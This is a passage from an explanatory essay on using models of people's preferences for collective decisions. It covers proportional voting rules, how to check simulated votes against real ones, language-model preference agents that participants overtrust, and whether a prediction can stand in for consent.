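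In the paper's virtual democracy experiment, one model for each country voted on new Moral Machine dilemmas. The experiment compared the results with the choices of a single model trained on an equal number of answers from every country. When the countries' preferences weren't already very similar, the proportional rules spread satisfaction much more equally than the single model did. The paper describes this as preliminary evidence that proportional rules could stop virtual democracy from giving majorities too much weight.

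### Proportional Sequential Borda

The rules above choose one option per round, but many simulated votes produce a ranking. Lederer's Proportional Sequential Borda makes each ranking proportional. It picks Borda winners one after another and lowers the weight of voters as they get what they want.

Each group starts with a budget equal to its share of the vote multiplied by the number of pairs. The rule then fills the collective ranking from the top:

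1. Find the Borda winner among the remaining options, using the budgets as weights, and put it in the next place.
2. Set its price at the number of options that are still below it.
3. Charge each group in proportion to its contribution to the winner's Borda score, but never more than it has left.

In the 60/40 example with opposite rankings, the budgets start at 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4.

| Place | Majority's budget | Minority's budget | Borda scores | Winner | Payment |
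|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.4 | A 10.8, B 9.6, C 8.4, D 7.2 | A | The majority pays 3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | D 4.8, C 3.0, B 1.2 | D | The minority pays 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | B 0.6, C 0.4 | B | The majority pays its last 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | C is the only option left | C | None |

The result is A, D, B, C. The majority agrees with four of the six pairs (A above each of the others, and B above C), and the minority agrees with the other two (D above B and D above C), as proportionality requires.

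Lederer proves that the rule always meets this requirement. A group never spends more points on an option than the number of pairs it gains from the option's place in the ranking, and all the groups together have at most 0.75 points left at the end. If a group that should have had two pairs got only one, it would have spent at most one point and have at least one left, which is impossible because that exceeds the 0.75 limit for all groups combined.

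The guarantee is exact only for voters who rank all the options identically. Almost no two people will do so with 40 options, so 40 similar voters in a hundred may count as 40 groups with 1% each. For groups whose members rank the options differently, Lederer proves a weaker guarantee that the members agree with the collective ranking, on average, on at least a quarter of the group's share of the pairs, minus a small constant. For 40% of the voters, that is only about 10% of the pairs. A more complicated version, the Flow-adjusting Borda rule, ensures that any group gets its full share of pairs in the collective ranking, but each of those pairs may match only one member's preference.

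A bigger limitation for many applications is that the ordinary Borda winner always ranks first, because the budgets start out in proportion to the votes. If a charity sends each donation to the top-ranked recipient and resets the budgets each time, the minority in the example could lose every time even though every ranking was proportional. The rule helps when lower places also matter, such as when a dispatcher chooses from a list of twelve or splits a truckload among several pantries. If only the winner matters, the designer needs a rule that carries balances over from one decision to the next, as Sequential Phragmén does.

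### Averaging angles instead of weights

A designer may prefer one fixed set of weights, so that people can see in advance how much each feature will count. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, asked whether any such rule can be proportional in the long run. They found one, the angular mean. It is the set of weights θ that minimises

Σᵢ αᵢ · angle(θ, θᵢ)²,

where θᵢ is the weights of voter i and αᵢ is that voter's share of the vote. Ordinary averaging minimises squared distances between the weights, while this method minimises squared angles.

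When two groups have shares of 60% and 40% and their weights are 150° apart, the ordinary average is only 38° from the majority's weights. The angular mean is 60° from them, which is 40% of the way to the minority's weights, so the minority wins 40% of disputes. With two groups, the angular mean gives each group its exact share of disputes, whatever the angle between their weights.

Baharav and colleagues prove a more general result for any number of voters. If the options are spread equally in all directions, each voter agrees with the angular mean, on average, on a fraction of pairs at least as large as their share of the vote, αᵢ. By the formula for agreement, this holds if the angular mean is never more than (1 − αᵢ) × 180° from voter i's weights, a limit of 108° for someone with 40% of the vote. If the angular mean were beyond this limit, rotating it to the other side of that voter would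 reduce the total of squared angles, which is impossible because the angular mean already minimizes that total.

The angular mean has no simple formula, so a computer has to search for it, usually starting from the ordinary average. Small errors do little harm, since no voter loses more than 5% of the pairs on average if the result is off by 9°.

When two groups have nearly opposite preferences, the angular mean can put most of its weight on a feature that neither cares about. Suppose the majority wants only large pantries, the minority wants only small ones, and both are indifferent to the building's age. The angular mean is then 72° from the majority's weights, with a weight of 0.31 on size and 0.95 on age. The rankings are proportional in the long run, but mostly because age in effect serves as a lottery between the two groups. A pantry that lost a donation because of its building's age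 would have good reason to complain.

A fixed set of weights also can't be proportional every time. If all the available pantries have buildings of the same age, only size separates them, and the final ranking is exactly the majority's. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed linear rule can avoid this problem completely, although the problem shrinks as the number of options grows. Proportional Sequential Borda can avoid it because it adjusts to the available options.

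### Five rules on three sets of preferences

Baharav and colleagues compared the angular mean with four other rules: ordinary averaging, the geometric median (which minimises distances rather than squared distances), Borda and Proportional Sequential Borda. They used models of 19 people from 412 Food Rescue, 404 people from the kidney surveys and 137 countries from Moral Machine. Every model had an equal vote. For each dataset, they drew 2,000 random batches of ten options and ranked each batch with all five rules.

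The long-run level is calculated by dividing each voter's average agreement with the results by that voter's share of the vote, then taking the lowest figure in the group. Proportionality requires this level to be at least 1.

On the original data, all the rules passed easily and did about equally well, with levels of 11 for food donations, 132 to 135 for kidneys and 111 for Moral Machine. The voters' weights were fairly similar, with average angles between pairs of voters of 62°, 57° and 21°, respectively.

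Passing a proportionality test for single voters, even at these high levels, is weak evidence that any of them is satisfied, especially when there are hundreds of voters. With 404 equal voters, each one deserves agreement on only about 0.25% of the pairs. A level of 133 therefore means that the worst-off kidney participant agreed with about 33% of pairs, while a random ranking would have given everyone about 50%. The worst-off participant did better in the other datasets, at about 58% for food donations and 81% for Moral Machine.

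To see what would happen with more disagreement, Baharav and colleagues reduced each dataset to two features, choosing the pair that made the angles between voters vary the most. For food donations, these were the time since the last donation and the total received so far. For kidneys, they were past alcoholism and criminal record. The long-run levels were now very different:

| Dataset with two features | Ordinary averaging | Angular mean | Geometric median | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
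|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

Borda still passed, but its worst-off voters agreed with only about 9% of pairs for food donations and 3% in each of the other two datasets. Proportional Sequential Borda raised this to about 30% for food donations and to 19% and 22% for the others. The angular mean also passed on all three, as the theorem predicts, but it left the worst-off kidney participant agreeing with less than 1% of pairs. A rule with a formal guarantee of proportionality can therefore protect a single voter much less than a rule that adjusts to each batch.

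A final test used smaller samples from the two-feature data, keeping only the most divided ones, in which voters fell into widely separated clusters. In these samples, the levels for Borda, ordinary averaging and the geometric median were close to the required level of 1 and often below it. The levels for the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda rose roughly in line with the number of voters, so the worst-off voter's agreement didn't shrink towards zero as voters were added.

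The rules behave substantially differently on the two-feature data, where people disagree sharply, but these data can't show how often real stakeholders disagree that much. Baharav and colleagues deliberately removed the features that people had in common, and with the full data the voters were so similar that no sample met the standard for the most divided groups. Some of the disagreement may not be real. If someone barely cares about either remaining feature, their small weights may be mostly estimation error, but rescaling makes them look like a definite preference.

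The size of the advantage also depends on how the votes are weighted. When Baharav and colleagues drew unequal weights at random, Proportional Sequential Borda still did better than Borda in all three two-feature datasets, but by much less. The levels for Borda and Proportional Sequential Borda were 3.3 and 3.8 for food donations, 4.9 and 14 for kidneys, and 2.6 and 10 for Moral Machine.

All of these experiments assume that the models' rankings match what the voters want. Lederer's guarantee relies on the same assumption, so a minority with inaccurate models would get its full share of influence, but for preferences its members might not recognise as their own. A trial on past decisions, with the stakeholders' own models, would show whether any group does noticeably better under a proportional rule than under Borda.

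### When sharing out is a bad idea

Some views don't deserve a share of the decisions. If a tenth of the voters want pantries that serve immigrants ranked last, proportionality would give them a tenth of the orderings. A designer can prevent this by setting limits that votes can't override, as Baum suggests, but then has to decide which views to exclude.

Proportional decision-making is also a poor fit for disagreements about facts. If 60% of the staff think that a pantry's freezer works and 40% think it is broken, sending the pantry meat 60% of the time makes no sense. Somebody should check the freezer. If nobody can, following the better-supported opinion every time will usually waste less food than alternating.

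Other decisions lose their value if the outcome alternates. A city that charges drivers to enter the centre in some months but not in others pays for the cameras but gives drivers little reason to change how they travel. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* acknowledges that real decisions often depend on each other, and suggests that voters could adjust their preferences after seeing earlier results. Simulated stakeholders could do this only if the designer included past decisions in their models' inputs.

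Consistency matters in itself when the decisions are about people. Two patients with identical records, ranked on different days, might get different places on a waiting list because it was the minority's turn on one of those days. Baharav and colleagues note that Proportional Sequential Borda is not consistent from one batch to the next, which is why they looked for a fixed rule. Fixed weights would score both patients the same, but they may achieve a fair balance by giving weight to something irrelevant, as the example of the pantries' buildings shows.

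Lederer also accepts that following the majority is right for some elections. The case for proportionality is strongest when there are many similar decisions, each with low stakes, and people disagree about values rather than facts. This describes decisions about food donations well but decisions about kidneys poorly.

### Choosing several answers at once

Inconsistency is not a problem if the result can include several answers. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses predicted preferences to summarize a population's opinions in a short list of statements. People describe their views in their own words. A language model then predicts how well any statement would capture each person's view, and it can write new statements to suit a group.

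To produce five statements from 100 people, the process looks for a statement that some group of 20 would rate as highly as possible, assigns it to them, and repeats this with the people who are left. Fish and colleagues prove that this guarantees a form of proportional representation if the language model generates statements and predicts ratings perfectly. In the simplest case, where the model predicts only whether a person approves of a statement, if there is a statement that 20 people would all approve of, at least one of them will be assigned a statement they approve of.

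They tried this on abortion policy, where a single compromise would probably satisfy few people. They collected opinions from 100 US residents, produced five statements, and asked 100 other residents to rate them. They then matched each statement to an equal number of people, and 84 of the 100 felt their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person gave a rating below "well", the middle of the scale.

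Real people gave these ratings, so they are better evidence than a model's prediction of its own success. But the figure measures only how well each person felt represented by the statement matched to them, not what they thought of the other four. The result shows that a short list can represent people who disagree. A legislature given the same five statements would still have to write one law, though, and the ratings don't show whether people would accept each other's statements as policy.

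## Checking the simulated vote against the real one

Developers usually test simulated stakeholders by counting how many individual choices they predict correctly. But people have to live with the collective result, and two equally accurate sets of models can produce different winners.

Suppose 1,000 residents are choosing between plans A and B. Of the 400 tenants, 300 want A, and so do 250 of the 600 homeowners, so A wins by 550 votes to 450. Two sets of models each predict 900 votes correctly. One set makes its 100 mistakes at random, while the other wrongly predicts that 100 of the tenants who want A will vote for B.

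| Votes | Tenants for A | Homeowners for A | Total for A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 300 | 250 | 550 | A |
| Predicted, random errors (expected) | 280 | 260 | 540 | A |
| Predicted, errors only against tenants | 200 | 250 | 450 | B |

If the errors are random, some of A's supporters are counted as voting for B and some of its opponents as voting for A, and the chance that B wins is less than one in 10,000. But B wins if the models make errors only against tenants, even though they are right about every homeowner and about three-quarters of the tenants.

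Each wrong prediction moves a vote from one option to the other, which changes the lead by two votes. Models with 90% accuracy can therefore shift the lead by up to 20 percentage points. If the real margin is smaller than that, accuracy alone can't guarantee the right winner.

Low accuracy on individual ballots doesn't guarantee a wrong result either. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had six language models fill in ballots for voters in US presidential elections and in Aarau, a Swiss city where residents voted on which local projects to fund. Agreement with individual ballots averaged 84.5% in the US elections, which had two options, but only 5.7% in Aarau's actual vote, which had many. Yet when the researchers counted the Swiss ballots with proportional rules, including the Method of Equal Shares, the real and simulated results agreed about 70% of the time.

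That figure is hard to interpret because Equal Shares tends to fund cheap projects that need little support. Even when 80% of the real voters were absent, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same. A good match may therefore come from a rule whose results barely depend on who votes, rather than from good predictions.

### What accuracy misses in online consultations

On platforms such as Polis, thousands of people submit proposals and vote for or against each other's. Nobody can read every proposal, so software predicts the missing votes, and the organisers look for agreement and conflict in the completed set. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) tests how well these predictions preserve the overall pattern of opinion.

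The data came from 14 consultations on three platforms, with between 126 and 54,421 participants each. The largest had 892,273 votes in 22 languages. Of the votes, 70% were used to train the models, 15% to choose the settings and the remaining 15% to test the models.

The simplest models predicted votes from those of people who had voted alike, or from votes on proposals that had attracted similar votes. Another kind copied a person's vote on the most similarly worded proposal. Others learned a list of numbers for each person and each proposal, and one of these, STUMP, started from the proposals' wording. The most elaborate, SBGCL, was a neural network that treated votes as links between people and proposals. The researchers also tried a language model, Qwen3-8B, on three smaller consultations. It was too slow for the largest consultation, which would have needed about 250 million predictions.

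They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on votes in favour and votes against, and compared it with several collective measures:

| Measure | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-rate hit ratio | The share of proposals whose predicted approval rate falls within the 95% margin of error around the observed votes | No model exceeded 95% on any consultation |
| Consensus distortion | The largest error in any group's approval rate for a proposal, averaged over the proposals | The best model averaged 21.7 points |
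| Community stability | Whether people who voted alike still form the same clusters after prediction (about 0 for chance, 100 for identical clusters) | The best model averaged 22.9 |
| Worst-group accuracy | Balanced accuracy for the group that the model predicts least well | Rose with overall accuracy |

Differences in balanced accuracy explained only 5% of the variation in the hit ratio, 14% in community stability and 13% in consensus distortion between political groups. SBGCL had the highest balanced accuracy but came fifth on hit ratio and community stability and sixth on consensus distortion. STUMP was slightly less accurate but distorted opinion much less, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked the wrong model for finding out where people agree.

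Equal accuracy for every group isn't enough either. In an example from Lequeu and colleagues, one group supports proposal 1 and opposes proposal 2, and another holds the opposite views. A model predicts 50% support for each proposal in each group. Because it is equally wrong about both groups, a standard fairness test shows no disparity, but the results don't show the conflict. The same kind of error can hide a minority's strong support for a proposal or make a popular proposal look divisive.

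The absolute scores may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. If 80 of 100 voters approve of a proposal, the 95% confidence interval is 71% to 87%. If those 100 people are unusually keen on the topic, a correct prediction of the approval rate among all participants could fall outside that range. Consensus distortion also uses the group with the largest error, which will often be a small one where a few wrong predictions change the approval rate a lot. The comparison between models is more reliable because they were all tested on the same data.

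Giving the models more of each person's votes to learn from improved balanced accuracy and consensus distortion, but hardly changed the hit ratio or community stability.

### Why participants' approval doesn't validate a model

If each model represents one person, one check is to ask that person whether the model represents them accurately. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, compared people's answers with how well their models predicted their preferences.

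Twelve people in the UK helped to build language-model agents that would represent them on household energy. All had used language models before, though two had only tried them once or twice. The process had four stages:

1. Participants filled in a survey about their values, personality, home and attitudes to energy.
2. GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a written description for the agent to follow.
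3. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, responded to three energy scenarios and saw how their agent responded. If the two differed substantially, the software revised the description and the agent tried again.
4. Participants and agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. But on the new scenarios, agreement between person and agent on which side to take ranged from full to almost none.

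The agents' errors also had a pattern. Some participants answered "neither", but no agent did, and the agents were more likely to express strong support or opposition. One proposal would have slowed the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever a participant and their agent took opposite sides on it, the participant opposed it and the agent supported it. In a simulated vote, these errors would all have added support for the proposal.

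The agents did best when participants agreed with one another, which is when a personal description matters least. Participants couldn't tell, because each saw only their own agent, which had usually given answers they liked by the end of the interview.

Fell suggests several other reasons for their confidence. People often accept general statements as descriptions of themselves, value things they helped to make, and like answers that show them in a good light. One participant wanted cheaper energy for poorer households to depend on when they used it, partly to discourage people from watching TV all day. The agent pointed out that these households might find it hard to change their routines. The participant then decided that the agent had "very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

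Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine". The gap between approval and accuracy is clear in this small group, but its cause is less certain. Participants rated only agents they had helped to build, so the study can't show how much of their trust came from taking part. The topics were also unfamiliar, and some participants might have answered differently on another day. That could explain many individual mismatches, but not why the agents' errors tended to go in the same direction.

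A designer therefore shouldn't treat approval as evidence that a model is accurate, though approval still matters as permission to use it. Complaints are better evidence, because someone who objects has usually found a specific error. In two cases, for example, an agent supported cheaper energy for poorer households when its participant didn't. The agents tended to keep this position until their descriptions explicitly said that the participant preferred other kinds of help.

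A designer can make approval more informative by showing people the cases where their model was wrong, as Lee and colleagues did at the food charity. The designer can also show people unlabelled answers from several models and ask which came from their own model. If they can't tell, their approval is weak evidence that the model represents them in particular.

### A test in five steps

A better test compares simulated votes with real votes on the same decisions. Even at the food charity, the researchers never held a real vote. They tested the models on pairs of recipients and compared the system's choices with the dispatchers' choices.

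| Step | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Hold a real vote on a sample of decisions | The models do well on test questions but not on the decisions the system will make |
| 2. Compare the winners and the full rankings | The simulated vote picks the wrong winner, or gets the winner right and the rest of the order wrong |
| 3. Break the errors down by group | Errors in opposite directions cancel in the total but misrepresent particular groups |
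| 4. Rerun both votes under other rules and weights | The match depends on the current rule or weights |
| 5. Repeat the test as preferences change | Models that used to be accurate have gone out of date |

For the first step, the designer should draw decisions at random from those the system will face, because hand-picked ones may be too easy. People should vote before they see any prediction, since some of Fell's participants adopted their agent's answer. If there are hundreds of options, each person can rank about ten from different parts of the predicted order. Asking people about a few decisions twice shows how much of any mismatch comes from inconsistency in their own answers.

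The sample also has to be large enough. If the real and simulated winners match in 18 of 20 decisions, the true match rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If they match in 90 of 100, the range narrows to 83% to 94%.

Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) offer a template for the second step in *LLM Voting*. They took the votes of 180 students on 24 possible projects for Zurich and had 180 language-model voters fill in the same kinds of ballot. In one version, each voter ranked their five favourite projects, and the researchers counted both sets of ballots with Borda points. To compare the two collective rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which in the absence of ties is

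τ = 1 − 2d/(number of pairs),

where d is the Kendall tau distance. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that half of the pairs are in opposite order. With 24 projects there are 276 pairs, so reversing 69 of them gives a τ of 0.5.

Yang and colleagues compared individual ballots separately, dividing the number of projects that two ballots share by the number that appear on either. Two ballots of five projects with three in common score 3/7, or 43%. The same calculation shows how varied the voters are. They warn that language models may produce less diverse collective results than people do, and found that the order of the projects affected the models' votes. They used GPT-4 and Llama 2, so newer models may behave differently.

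The designer should also record how the predicted winner did in the real vote. Choosing a pantry that came second by half a point does much less harm than choosing one that most voters ranked near the bottom.

A test of simulated voters should replace all the voters at once. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used data from groups of three to five people who had discussed political questions in writing. A language model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the model revised it. The researchers trained other models to write the criticisms in the participants' place. When a model replaced only one person, good and bad models led to similar statements, probably because the drafting model tended to ignore unusual criticisms. The differences became much clearer when models replaced the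 whole group.

In the third step, the designer subtracts each group's real support for an option from its predicted support and keeps the sign. In Qi and colleagues' study of American elections, Claude's errors for men and women in 2016 had opposite signs and nearly cancelled out, so its overall Democratic share was only 0.1 points off. Claude also underestimated Democratic support among people with no more than a high school education in all three elections, by up to 10.8 points. A designer who checked only race would have missed the errors for gender and education.

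Some small groups will show large errors by chance. When Qi and colleagues divided racial groups by gender, they shuffled the gender labels 1,000 times to see how large the worst error would be if gender made no difference. Claude's worst error was larger than this in 2012 and 2016, but not in 2020.

The fourth step requires no new votes. In the example of the tenants and homeowners, B would be the real winner if the group weights gave tenants less than 25% of the vote. The models that err against tenants would then pass a test that only compared winners. If the tenants' weight later rose above 25%, A should win, but the simulated vote would still elect B.

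For each voting rule, the designer should compare the winner from the simulated ballots with the winner from the real ones. If two rules pick different winners from the real ballots, choosing between them is a question of fairness that better predictions won't settle. Jarrett and colleagues use a similar test to define a good representative. They judge a model by the worst mismatch in outcomes across a range of decision procedures, not by whether it copies everything a person would say.

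The fifth step matters because a test covers only the time when people voted. Llama's error in the overall Democratic share was 1.4 points in 2020 but 8.3 points in 2012, so a good result in one election didn't guarantee a good result in another. Lequeu and colleagues tested on held-out votes from the same consultations they used for training, which can't establish whether a model will still work a year later. An organisation could send a small random share of its decisions, perhaps one in 200, to a real vote. It should score the models on those votes before retraining on them, or the models will look more accurate than they are.

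### A correct prediction is not consent

Even if a simulated vote passed every test, people could object that predicting someone's choice is different from getting their permission. You may be certain that a friend would lend you their car, but you still have to ask. A real vote also lets people discuss the options, change their minds, refuse to take part and accept responsibility for the result.

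Researchers who study such systems often share this concern. Lequeu and colleagues say that predicted votes should not replace genuine participation. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulations and do not advocate using them in place of human accountability. Majumdar and colleagues distinguish people who want to vote but face barriers from people who deliberately abstain. A predicted ballot would override the choice of someone who abstains in protest.

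One reply is that people can consent to the arrangement without approving every decision. At the food charity, participants trained the models, most chose which model would represent them, and a dispatcher made the final decision. If people can also inspect, replace and withdraw their model, the arrangement is much like appointing a proxy. Fell's participants similarly preferred an agent that advised them and acted only with explicit permission, at least at first. For later uses such as research, most would give general consent if they could opt out of particular projects.

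This is a good reply for people who trained and approved a model, but not for personas. No member of a labour union has agreed to the union's persona unless the union itself approves the model and can withdraw it.

The safeguards also have limits. A dispatcher can catch obvious mistakes and take responsibility for the result, but can't consent on a volunteer's behalf. Inspection depends on people noticing errors, and Fell's participants missed patterns that appeared only when the researcher compared all the agents. Some liked the idea of an agent because they didn't want to spend time on energy decisions, so they might not check it often. So an organisation should give people the test results for their group, examples of their own model's mistakes, and an easy way to withdraw.

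How much the objection matters depends on where the authority to decide comes from. A food charity is already entitled to choose where its donations go, so a simulated vote can give stakeholders more influence than they would otherwise have. An election gets its authority from people actually voting, which even a perfect prediction can't replace.
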